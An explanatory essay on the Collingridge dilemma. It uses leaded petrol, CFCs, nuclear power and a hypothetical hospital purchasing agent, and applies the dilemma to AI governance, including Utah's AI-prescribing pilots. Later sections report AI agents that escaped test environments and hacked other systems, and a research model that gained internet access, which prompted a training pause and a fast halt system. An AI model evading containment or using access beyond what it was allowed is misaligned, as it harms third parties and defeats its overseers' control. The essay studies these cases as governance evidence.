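The Collingridge dilemma includes two favorable conditions, which are that a technology is easy to change at first and that its harms eventually become known. If change were difficult from the start, or if the harms stayed hidden, the situation would be worse than Collingridge described, but timing would no longer be the problem. A government could escape the dilemma if it could learn of the harms while the technology was still easy to change. It could also escape if change always remained easy, because it could then wait for the harms to appear before acting.

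### How leaded petrol became hard to remove

Collingridge used the history of lead to show how a single expert can dominate a field. That history also shows how a technology becomes entrenched as other technologies, firms and habits come to depend on it.

Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how lead came to be added to petrol. In the early 1920s General Motors had a powerful new engine that knocked because the petrol ignited too soon. Thomas Midgley, who later helped choose CFCs for refrigerators, found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Alcohol also stopped it. Bill Kovarik, who contributed a panel to the chapter, recounts that in October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised the mixture there. By April 1925 his company had invested in making tetraethyl lead, and he and his boss were telling the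 public that there was no known alternative.

Stopping leaded petrol would have been fairly easy then. New York State banned it after about a dozen workers died making the additive, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. Over seven months, the committee studied 252 people, including garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still reveal lead poisoning and urged the government to continue the research. The government's health service never did, and for the next 40 years the companies behind the additive carried out and paid for all the studies of it.

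Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that almost every driver would be using leaded petrol by the time officials noticed. By the mid-1930s the additive was in at least 70% of American petrol. Its manufacturer refused to supply wholesalers who sold alcohol blends, and in 1936 a federal agency ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol. The alternatives were eventually forgotten, and a researcher at MIT who began studying alcohol as a motor fuel in 1974 did not know that anyone had done so before him.

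Entrenchment also delayed the science. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the industry had paid for, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics objected that everyone in the factory had breathed the fumes, so he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson finally published evidence that all these people were contaminated. He and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as bodies did before industry. Time doesn't reveal harms unless someone looks for them, and for decades the people with the money to look were selling the additive.

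In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered oil companies to gradually reduce the lead in petrol. The makers of lead additives sued and won at first, but lost on appeal in 1976. By then they had also lost the support of General Motors, which had sold its share of the additive business in 1962 and announced in 1970 that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the car industry, which had needed leaded petrol, now needed unleaded. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol halved and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%.

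This history clearly supports the premise that late control is costly and slow. It fits the premise about early knowledge less well, because doctors had known since Roman times that lead is poisonous. In 1925 people were uncertain how much harm small doses would do, but they knew such harm was possible. The dilemma can therefore arise even when people have identified the danger, if the evidence falls short of what a government requires before it acts. A government that required less evidence, as advocates of precaution recommend, could have kept the ban.

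### Knowledge that comes late and knowledge that never comes

According to both the Collingridge dilemma and the argument from incomplete knowledge, no one can reliably predict a new technology's harms. In the dilemma, the necessary knowledge arrives too late, whereas in the argument from incomplete knowledge, it never arrives in full, however long we wait.

Lead is an example of both problems. In the 1960s, American health officials considered a child's blood lead too high if it reached 60 micrograms per decilitre. In the 1970s they lowered the limit to 40 and then to 30. Researchers later found damage to children's intelligence at levels as low as 5, and no level now appears safe for a child's developing brain. An official who set the limit at 40 had half a century more evidence than the committee of 1925, but would still have considered a level of 20 safe for a child.

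Regulators who act late can therefore be overconfident too. They may even be more prone to it than those who act early, because they have many studies to cite and may forget to ask what those studies measured. Industry witnesses long judged leaded petrol by counting deaths and cases of severe brain damage, which left out children who did slightly worse at school. Similarly, chemists knew for a decade that CFCs destroy ozone before anyone discovered how much ozone had been lost over Antarctica.

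Collingridge would probably have agreed. According to Genus and Stirling, he followed the philosopher Karl Popper in regarding error as an unavoidable part of being human, and he rejected the view that a rational decision must be fully justifiable. He wanted people to keep scrutinising established technologies for as long as debate was possible. The sentence about consequences becoming "apparent" simplifies his position.

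What his dilemma adds is the cost of changing course. Suppose that the hospital's purchasing agent has a hidden fault that does damage worth H dollars a year. Someone notices it after T years, replacing the agent takes another D years, and the replacement costs C dollars. The total loss is

H(T + D) + C.

Incomplete knowledge makes T longer, and for some harms T never ends. Entrenchment increases D and C. In the agent's first months, the owner can go back to the clerks within a month for $10,000. A few years later, the clerks have left, the suppliers have closed their telephone lines, and the storeroom is too small for anything but daily deliveries, so replacing the agent takes two years and costs $1.5 million. If the fault costs $120,000 a year, the losses are as follows.

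| | Change takes a month and costs $10,000 | Change takes two years and costs $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices after one year | $140,000 | $1.86 million |
| Someone notices after five years | $620,000 | $2.34 million |

With these invented figures, entrenchment does more damage than ignorance. The hospital loses less if it finds the fault after five years and the agent is still cheap to change than if it finds the fault after one year and the agent is entrenched. The owner of an entrenched agent may find the fault and sensibly leave it alone, because a replacement would take more than 12 years to pay for itself. But if the fault kills patients, H is so large that the loss depends almost entirely on how soon someone notices, even when change is cheap.

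People often confuse the dilemma with the tendency of technology to develop faster than regulators can respond, which *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) calls the pacing problem. A faster legislature would help with the pacing problem but wouldn't remove the dilemma, because a law passed on the day a product launches can draw only on what people know that day.

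Regulators sometimes know enough about a new technology to act early. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its release in late 2022. Misuse of personal data was already a familiar harm, and regulators had rules against it.

### Risks that governments did control

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the American environmental law professor Edward Parson uses this difference between a new technology and a new kind of harm to argue that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. He accepts that knowledge and control tend to come at different times, but he thinks the experience of rich democracies since the 1970s refutes the extreme view that they can't control technological risks at all. He describes three types of risk that have been easier to manage and three that have been harder.

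| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: familiar causes of harm | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste | Good, even if the technology is new | Ordinary regulation |
| Easier: systems with many built-in safeguards | Nuclear power, airliners | Poor for rare disasters | Strong, with few sites or standard designs |
| Easier: scientific research | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very poor | Strong, through public funding and a small community |
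| Harder: newly discovered causes of harm | Smog, ozone loss | Poor at first | Weak, because the industry already exists |
| Harder: effects that depend on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering | Poor until people use it | Weak, because it means policing behaviour |
| Harder: loosely defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology | Poor, and different for each use | Weak, because rules miss their target |

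Even if no regulator understands how a new engine works, chemists can measure the gases it emits. As Parson puts it, "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". In nuclear power and aviation, strong control makes up for poor knowledge, because engineers can keep adding safeguards without knowing exactly which failure each will prevent, and few people campaign for less safety.

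Nuclear power is an awkward example for Collingridge, who considered it the worst case of his dilemma. Parson compares the roughly 4,000 deaths that a United Nations forum projected from Chernobyl's radiation with the 13,200 Americans killed by pollution from coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone, by one organisation's estimate. The comparison favours nuclear power, but it hardly shows that people escape the dilemma, since power companies were still burning coal decades after doctors learned that its smoke kills. Late control can work, although many people die first. The same organisation estimated 23,600 deaths for 2004, and Parson credits tighter controls for the fall.

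Collingridge also objected to nuclear power for reasons that apply even if its death toll is low. Reactors are huge, expensive and slow to build, so a country that comes to regret them has already spent most of the money.

Parson is cautious about calling these cases successes. Governments let companies put millions of polluting cars on the road before beginning to clean them up, which works only if the environment can tolerate the delay. A few decades without a disaster may be too short a test of a system whose disasters are rare. He also concedes that the expert reviews in the research cases may have been little more than a ritual before a gamble that happened to succeed.

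A more serious difficulty is that regulators need to know which type of risk they face, and early on they may not. In 1930 CFCs would have looked like the easiest type, because they avoided the familiar dangers of earlier refrigerants. They are now classed with risks from newly discovered causes of harm, but only because chemists discovered such a cause in 1974. Leaded petrol is similar, since lead was a familiar poison but its effects at very low doses were unfamiliar. Parson's types explain well why some past risks were harder to control than others. They are less useful for predicting which new risks will be harder to control, except where a technology already shows signs of belonging to a harder type.

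AI does show such signs. The term covers both spam filters and the hospital's purchasing agent, so a rule for "AI" may be pointless for the first and too weak for the second. Its risks also depend on how people use it. Currie and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot, which becomes much riskier if someone uses it for mental health advice. Regulators can avoid part of this problem by writing rules for particular uses, such as ordering injectable drugs, but they then have to keep up with new uses.

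### Who is supposed to be in control

Some critics think Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply, as if engineers finished a product and society then felt its effects. Genus and Stirling trace this objection to Johnston (1984) and Kiran (2012). The hospital's agent, for example, keeps changing after it arrives. Nurses find workarounds, suppliers adjust their catalogues to suit it, and the software company changes it in response to both. There may be no single day when it stops being new and becomes established. Kiran therefore prefers to have people from several disciplines work on a technology while it is taking shape, instead of dividing its history into the time before it is established and the time after.

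In 1985 Collingridge replied that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive, but it is fair. His account of entrenchment is all about firms, habits and experts, and the dilemma holds as long as a technology becomes harder to change over time, even if there is no sharp line between early and late.

The objection has more force against the word "control", because it is unclear from Collingridge's sentence who would do the controlling. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the three assumptions underlying the dilemma, which concern power and actors, time, and knowledge. In 1925 a ban on leaded petrol would have been cheap for American motorists, who could have used alcohol blends, but expensive for General Motors. The children who would breathe the lead were absent when the government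 discussed it with the companies. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that Collingridge noticed such people were missing, but criticise him for not explaining how to identify them in advance or give them any influence.

### When people's values change too

A regulator who waits for evidence of harm also needs a stable idea of what counts as harm. Kudina and Verbeek argue in *Ethics from Within* (2019) that technologies change the values people use to judge them. Early on, nobody knows how a technology will affect those values, and by the time the effect is clear, the technology is hard to redirect.

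Their example is Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera. Someone in a café could usually see when a stranger pointed a phone at her, but she might not know when a stranger wearing the glasses was filming her. Suppose everybody wore them for ten years and people gradually stopped expecting privacy in cafés. A regulator who then asked whether the glasses had done harm might hear that they hadn't. She couldn't easily tell whether the early fears had been mistaken or whether people had got used to the loss of privacy.

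This is another gap in knowledge that a longer list of scenarios wouldn't fill. The hospital's owner could correctly predict that nurses will stop reading labels and still not know whether, in ten years, anyone will think they should read them.

Kudina and Verbeek consider imagined moral futures too speculative to rely on, but they don't want to give up on anticipation and only regulate experiments as they unfold. Instead they studied online discussions of Google Glass to see how people were already redefining privacy. One weakness of this modest method is that people who comment on a new gadget are not a fair sample of those who would later have to live with it. Another is that Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, so nobody could compare the comments with the values of a society that had adopted it.

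Not all values shift this much. People consider lower intelligence in children a harm now and would have in 1925. The argument matters most for privacy, friendship, work and education, where people disagree about what they have lost.

### Evidence about AI in 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025 and again in its 2026 edition. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected.

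The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but waiting goes wrong for a different reason. Collingridge feared that a technology would become too hard to change. The evidence dilemma also covers dangers that arrive suddenly, perhaps from a month-old model that nobody depends on yet. Keeping a technology easy to change would not help much against these dangers, because the harm could happen before anyone had a reason to change it.

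School districts have had to choose between acting early and waiting. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026), New York City banned the use of generative AI by elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Two months later, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* covered a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which (about 3%) could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

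The districts acted when little was known about the effects. In Collingridge's scheme, control should also be easy at that stage, yet a school can't stop a student from using a chatbot at home. AI is already well established in education, but the evidence on its effects is still at an early stage, so the districts have neither good knowledge nor full control. Their bans may slow research by leaving fewer classrooms to study, although New York's could also give researchers a useful comparison if similar schools elsewhere allow AI.

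Better studies would help the districts decide, but their knowledge would still be incomplete. Most trials will measure what researchers already think is important and can test within a year or so, such as exam results. If the districts lift their bans because exam results look good, they could miss other harms, as experts did when they judged leaded petrol by counting deaths.

A dispute in Europe concerns how early legal control should begin. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*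 (October 2026) mentions lawyers who argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply to such tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether an agent that escapes into the real world during a laboratory test counts as that.

There are good reasons to exempt research. Most of it is harmless, and it is how people discover dangers. But the exemption works well only if AI does little harm during testing, and these agents hacked other systems during testing. If the lawyers are right, the AI Act exempts AI from control at the stage when Collingridge thought control was easiest.

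The case also tests Parson's view that research is one of the easier risks to manage. He was thinking mainly of publicly funded science, where a government can withhold money or declare a moratorium. He also expected private researchers to follow public agencies' example, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research and compete with one another.

Anthropic has tried to act before the evidence is complete. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of further AI, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended filing for its sale of shares, dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Such a rule avoids the worst of the dilemma because nobody has to wait until the consequences are apparent.

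It is only as good as the forecast, though, and outsiders can't easily check this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before the filing, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This seems to conflict with the company's statement that its conclusion did not rest on observation, but METR and the company may have measured different things. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up too. A company about to sell shares also has reasons to sound confident about its progress, although the law punishes misleading statements in such filings.

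Collingridge wrote as if nobody knows a technology's harms early on. With AI, as with leaded petrol, the developers may know a good deal that regulators don't. A law that gave regulators access to this information would help even if it didn't improve anyone's predictions.

It is less clear that AI has ever been easy to control. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that rivalry between states makes the dilemma worse because governments justify trade restrictions and subsidies with a very broad idea of national security, and so learn less from one another's regulation. Shen describes incentives but does not measure their effect. The incentives are old. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, a public health official who was also a paid consultant to the makers of leaded petrol, agreed in a private letter that lead was undesirable in the human body. He added that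 progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations".

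## Making decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge thought people would go on being wrong about new technologies, so he advised them to choose options whose mistakes they could find early and correct cheaply, rather than expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, traces this advice to Collingridge's view that people decide about new technologies under ignorance. They can't list the possible outcomes, so they can't work out which choice has the highest expected value. But they can address the other half of the dilemma by keeping the technology easy to change.

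A hospital owner who followed this advice would spend less time guessing what mistakes her purchasing agent might make. She would ask how soon she would notice one and how much it would cost to go back to using clerks.

### What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge called a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can soon undo at little expense. (AI researchers also use "corrigible" for systems that accept correction, which is a separate idea.)

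The owner can make it quicker and cheaper to change the system later without knowing what the fault will be, for instance by keeping two clerks and renting the software by the month. Noticing a fault sooner is harder, because she has to decide what to watch.

The control cost of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. People often can't estimate this cost in advance. When they can't, Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they are abandoned.

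Flexibility means keeping options open, so that nobody depends on a single technology. A hospital that can order supplies by telephone, through a website or an agent is more flexible than one whose suppliers accept orders only from agents.

A decision is insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake so fast that a wrong choice turns out little worse than the right one. Unlike choosing the site of a new hospital, choosing a brand of gloves for a ward is insensitive to error, because staff who dislike one brand can order another the next week.

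Collingridge also identified signs that a technology will be inflexible: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a great deal of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power stations, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the Space Shuttle. Unlike harms, they are visible before the technology is in use. But their absence can be falsely reassuring when the technology is software. A purchasing agent shows none of them on its first day, and becomes hard to change only as the hospital comes to depend on it.

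### The hedging circle

People sometimes make a technology hard to change by trying to be safe. Collingridge's main example, which he called the hedging circle, comes from energy planning. Large power stations take years to build, so planners have to guess years ahead how much electricity people will want. A shortage means blackouts, whereas spare capacity only costs money, so the planners guess high. Once the new stations are running, suppliers have plenty of electricity to sell, and consumers adjust by using more of it. Demand grows much as the planners forecast, and they guess high again.

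Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity and its planners build enough power stations to supply 130. The power companies sell the surplus cheaply, households install electric heating, and consumption rises to 125, so the planners seem to have been nearly right. If they had built for 110, households might have kept heating with gas and consumption might have stopped at 108, and the planners would also have seemed nearly right.

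The circle depends on having only one main way to add supply. If a new station takes ten years to build, underestimating demand is a disaster, so building more large stations seems to risk the least harmful mistakes. Saving energy or building small local plants looks reckless by comparison. But if planners could add a small plant in a year, they could start with a low estimate and build more if demand exceeded it.

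The hospital's owner could create a similar circular pattern with gloves. Afraid of running out, she tells the agent to order a third more than the wards use. Nurses with full cupboards then change their gloves more often, so the agent's records make it look as if the hospital needed the extra boxes.

### Popper and Lindblom

Collingridge adopted Popper's fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be false, however good the reasons for it. Popper thought that people learn by looking for mistakes in their ideas, and he wanted governments to do the same through "piecemeal social engineering". A government would try a change in a limited part of society and see what went wrong before extending it.

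The political scientist Charles Lindblom came to a similar conclusion from studying how officials work. In his 1959 article on "muddling through", he argued that nobody can gather and process enough information to plan comprehensively. Officials do better to make small changes to what already exists, while the people affected adjust to one another and object to mistakes the officials would have missed. This approach, known as incrementalism, can still produce large changes as the small ones add up.

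Collingridge wanted the groups involved to share power, each with a veto. That might have protected the children who breathed lead from petrol, if anyone had represented them. But a veto can also block a correction. If the makers of leaded petrol had held one in 1973, they could have stopped the American government from starting to remove the lead.

### What flexibility is worth

Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility is usually expensive. Suppose the owner can install her agent in two ways. In the rigid version she dismisses the clerks, turns most of the storeroom into a ward and signs a five-year contract. In the flexible version she keeps two clerks and the storeroom, and pays by the month.

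In arbitrary units, the rigid version is worth 200 if all goes well and −300 if an unforeseen harm appears. The flexible version is worth 170 if all goes well and 70 if the harm appears, because she can soon switch back. If q is the chance of such a harm, the expected values are

rigid: 200(1 − q) − 300q = 200 − 500q

flexible: 170(1 − q) + 70q = 170 − 100q.

They are equal when 400q = 30, so q = 7.5%. Above that, the flexible version has the higher expected value.

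| Chance of an unforeseen harm | Rigid version | Flexible version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 170 |
| 2% | 190 | 168 |
| 7.5% | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 150 |
| 50% | −50 | 120 |

The owner can make this comparison without a list of harms. She needs to estimate q, but a rough estimate may be enough. An adviser who puts q at 15% and one who puts it at 60% would recommend the same version.

The comparison also depends on how bad the harm would be and whether switching back would help. If the rigid version could end at −1,000 instead of −300, the flexible version would be better whenever the chance of harm was above about 2.7%. But if the hospital would lose 300 from the harm under either version, perhaps because the harm happens before anyone can switch back, the owner would give up 30 units without any benefit.

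Croy's main criticism of Collingridge is similar. Collingridge thought people could judge a system's flexibility without predicting how the system would interact with its surroundings. Croy objects that the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks only if mistakes will be serious or frequent enough, which is itself a prediction. In 1908 nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, because nobody had the foresight or the means to do it. Croy adds that people who knew nothing about the future might as well choose at random.

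He is right about the price, but choosing at random goes too far. The owner can find out how long it takes to rehire a clerk even if she knows nothing about what might make her want one. If the flexible version cost no more than the rigid one, she would have good reason to prefer it. Even at a cost of 30, minimax regret favours the flexible version without using any probabilities. Choosing it would leave her at most 30 units worse off than choosing the rigid version, compared with 370 if she made the opposite choice. That rule still relies on the figure of −300.

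Croy's proposal is milder than Collingridge's. He would make sure that some, but not necessarily all, of the options a society develops are easy to correct. For example, if three hospitals in a region dismissed their clerks and seven kept them, the region would still have people who knew how to order heparin by telephone.

### Technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience using it. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is a mixed case because engineers have run reactors for over half a century, but some of the waste must be stored safely for up to 10,000 years.

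On this view, a company that releases an experimental technology is conducting an experiment on society, whether or not it admits this. Van de Poel wants people to conduct these experiments deliberately, under rules like those for medical research, and he adapted 16 conditions from codes of medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the results while respecting privacy; be able and willing to stop; contain the risks; expand gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience |
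| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let participants influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people, leave them out or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

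Several of these restate Collingridge's advice. The medical codes add a concern for the people who bear the risk, whom a calculation in arbitrary units leaves out.

One of Van de Poel's conditions is that there is good reason to expect some benefit from a new technology. He doesn't require anyone to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, because the figures needed to compare them seldom exist. This is realistic, but almost any company could meet the condition, so the protection has to come from his other conditions.

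Such an experiment is also harder to learn from than one in a laboratory, where scientists can hold everything else constant. *Editors’ Overview*, an introduction to a collection on experiments and new technologies, reports the philosopher Kroes's argument that "control" loses this standard meaning when people experiment with technology in society. If shortages fall in the year the owner installs her agent, the cause may be the agent, a better supplier or a mild winter. She could learn more by using the agent on two wards and comparing them with two similar wards that still rely on clerks.

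### Utah's prescribing pilot

A staged release, in which a technology reaches more people or works with less supervision only after it passes a check, can meet many of these conditions. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the industry's regulator agrees.

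In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan for physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews all cases afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI referred to a person.

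To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If the AI made no dangerous mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it makes such mistakes less than 3% of the time. No mistakes in 500 would lower the limit to 0.6%. These limits are weak, because if one prescription in 500 caused serious harm, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no incidents in 500 patients.

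The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is also weak evidence that the AI would be safe alone, because the physicians would stop a dangerous prescription before it reached anyone. How often they disagree with the AI is better evidence. The 95% target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, a result that could occur even if the true disagreement rate were as high as about 10%. Those disagreements would matter much more if they were about pregnant patients than if they were about the strength of a cream.

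But the stages do limit how many people a bad system can hurt before someone stops it. Suppose the AI writes a dangerous prescription for one patient in 50. The two physicians would see about two of these prescriptions in the first stage, probably before any patient used them. If the company had released the AI to 50,000 people at once, about 1,000 of them would have received a dangerous prescription.

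Sampling gives much less protection. Suppose the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a month in the final stage, and two of them are dangerous in ways patients don't notice. A 10% sample each month has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two, so the fault would typically go undetected for several months.

Utah has set stricter requirements for some medicines. A company called Legion runs a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions and refers patients to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, a physician checks the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the threshold rises to 99%. If physicians agreed with every decision, the upper limits on the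 true disagreement rate would be 1.2% for the first group and 0.3% for the second.

Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, and the special permission ends if nobody extends the contract. An established technology, by contrast, usually continues unless someone manages to stop it. Patients and third parties who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation under any law the contract doesn't waive.

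### Stopping quickly

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains such models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

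The halt system makes a correction much faster once somebody has ordered it, but it doesn't help people notice the problem. Noticing the problem may take far longer than 35 seconds. Even in 35 seconds, a program with a connection of one gigabit per second could send out more than four gigabytes. Stopping a model's output also doesn't reverse what the model has already done, such as changing a password on someone else's machine.

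The pause shows that a leading AI company can stop work for more than a week while its rivals continue. It came at a good time by Collingridge's standards, since customers don't yet depend on a model that is still in training. However, OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to start again.

### A replacement that was ready

People can also prepare an alternative before they know which danger will make it necessary. Much of the cryptography on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore ran a long international competition to find replacements and published the first resulting "post-quantum" standards in 2024.

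Two years later, the standards proved useful against a different threat. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms, but states that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards. Both companies brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

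The standards only had to provide a replacement based on different mathematics, so nobody writing them had to foresee that AI would find these weaknesses. This is Collingridge's advice at its best, because the work proved useful before anyone had built the quantum computer that prompted it.

A replacement is useful only if it doesn't fail along with the original. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems involving lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the standards, though they expect it to improve. NIST had already chosen some backups that don't depend on lattices. These took extra work, which may yet prove worthwhile.

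Even a perfect replacement can't protect messages that someone has already copied, because a spy who recorded encrypted traffic in 2025 can keep it until he can read it. It was also lucky that the companies that found the weaknesses reported them to the government. Criminals who found them would have kept quiet, and the switch would have continued at its old pace.

### Harms that leave no second try

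Nobody can correct a decision that has killed everyone, so the remedy doesn't work for the kind of ruin that Taleb and colleagues fear. Collingridge's answer was that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. For the developer of a very capable AI model, that would probably mean not publishing the weights.

But a small step can also be irreversible. Releasing a few insects on one farm is a modest trial, but their descendants won't stay on the farm. A company could release a slightly more capable model every month and find out only afterwards which release had made the change permanent. Refusing to act can be irreversible too, if the technology would have prevented a disaster. Collingridge's rule works best when people can tell where the point of no return is and lose little by waiting before they reach it.

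### Harms that appear slowly

The first two stages of the acne pilot need to last only four and eight weeks. In both checks, the physicians would miss any harm that takes a year to develop, however carefully they looked.

One response is to expand more slowly. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and causes an illness that takes ten years to appear. If the number of users doubles every year, 1,024,000 people will be using the product by the time the first users fall ill. If it doubles every three years, only about 10,000 will. The slower growth reduces the number exposed by about 99%, even if nobody knows in advance what the illness will be.

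If the product turns out to be harmless, though, about a million people will have gone without it for no reason. A regulator would have to defend the delay for ten years, with no evidence of harm, against a company with a million willing customers. Slow growth also wouldn't have revealed the harm from CFCs, because the first refrigerator buyers were no more likely to be harmed than anyone else.

### Competition and the will to stop

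A company may not want to stop even if it can do so in 35 seconds. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge thought competition discourages correction, because rivals concentrate on perfecting the same technology instead of exploring alternatives, and the people in charge become less willing to question it.

One remedy is to agree on the conditions for stopping before much money is at stake and to let an outsider apply them. Utah does this by requiring its written approval at each stage. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, argues that calling a technology an experiment implies that people can cancel it or at least adjust it. In *Control in Crisis*, a 2020 forum in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a former president of the European Research Council adds that control comes in degrees. She points out that it took enormous engineering effort and political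 pressure to make machines as safe as people now expect.

An outsider's power to stop a technology tends to weaken as the technology spreads. Ending the acne pilot after 100 patients would disappoint few people, but a politician who ended it once 200,000 patients were used to paying $4.99 a month without visiting a doctor could lose an election. Utah also has no power over what a company does in other states. Governments could agree to stop a technology together, but each would have to trust the others to do so.

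### The cost of staying small

A flexible system often gives up the savings that come with size. One large power station may produce cheaper electricity than fifty small plants, as long as building it doesn't turn out to be a mistake. Croy also argues that an inflexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Genus and Stirling see a similar tension with climate change, which may require a faster and broader transformation than small steps seem to allow.

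Their partial reply is that many small steps can add up to a radical change. Solar power supports this, since factories make panels by the million and a buyer who regrets the first panel needn't buy a second. But some things, such as bridges, are useful only when complete.

In the numerical example, if the flexible version were worth only 100 units instead of 170 when all goes well, the chance of an unforeseen harm would have to exceed about 21% before flexibility was the better choice. A chance that high may be implausible for a technology that people understand fairly well.

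### People who never agreed to the trial

Adults who join the acne pilot give informed consent, but consent protects only the people who are asked. If the AI prescribed antibiotics too freely, resistant bacteria could infect people who never agreed to the pilot. The dialysis patients in the owner's hospital didn't agree to an AI purchasing agent either.

Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can work for most technologies. Nobody could identify everyone who might be affected, and requiring unanimous agreement would let one person block something that benefits millions. It is also impossible to inform people about risks that are still unknown. He therefore asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, he adds the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, along with the conditions on justice.

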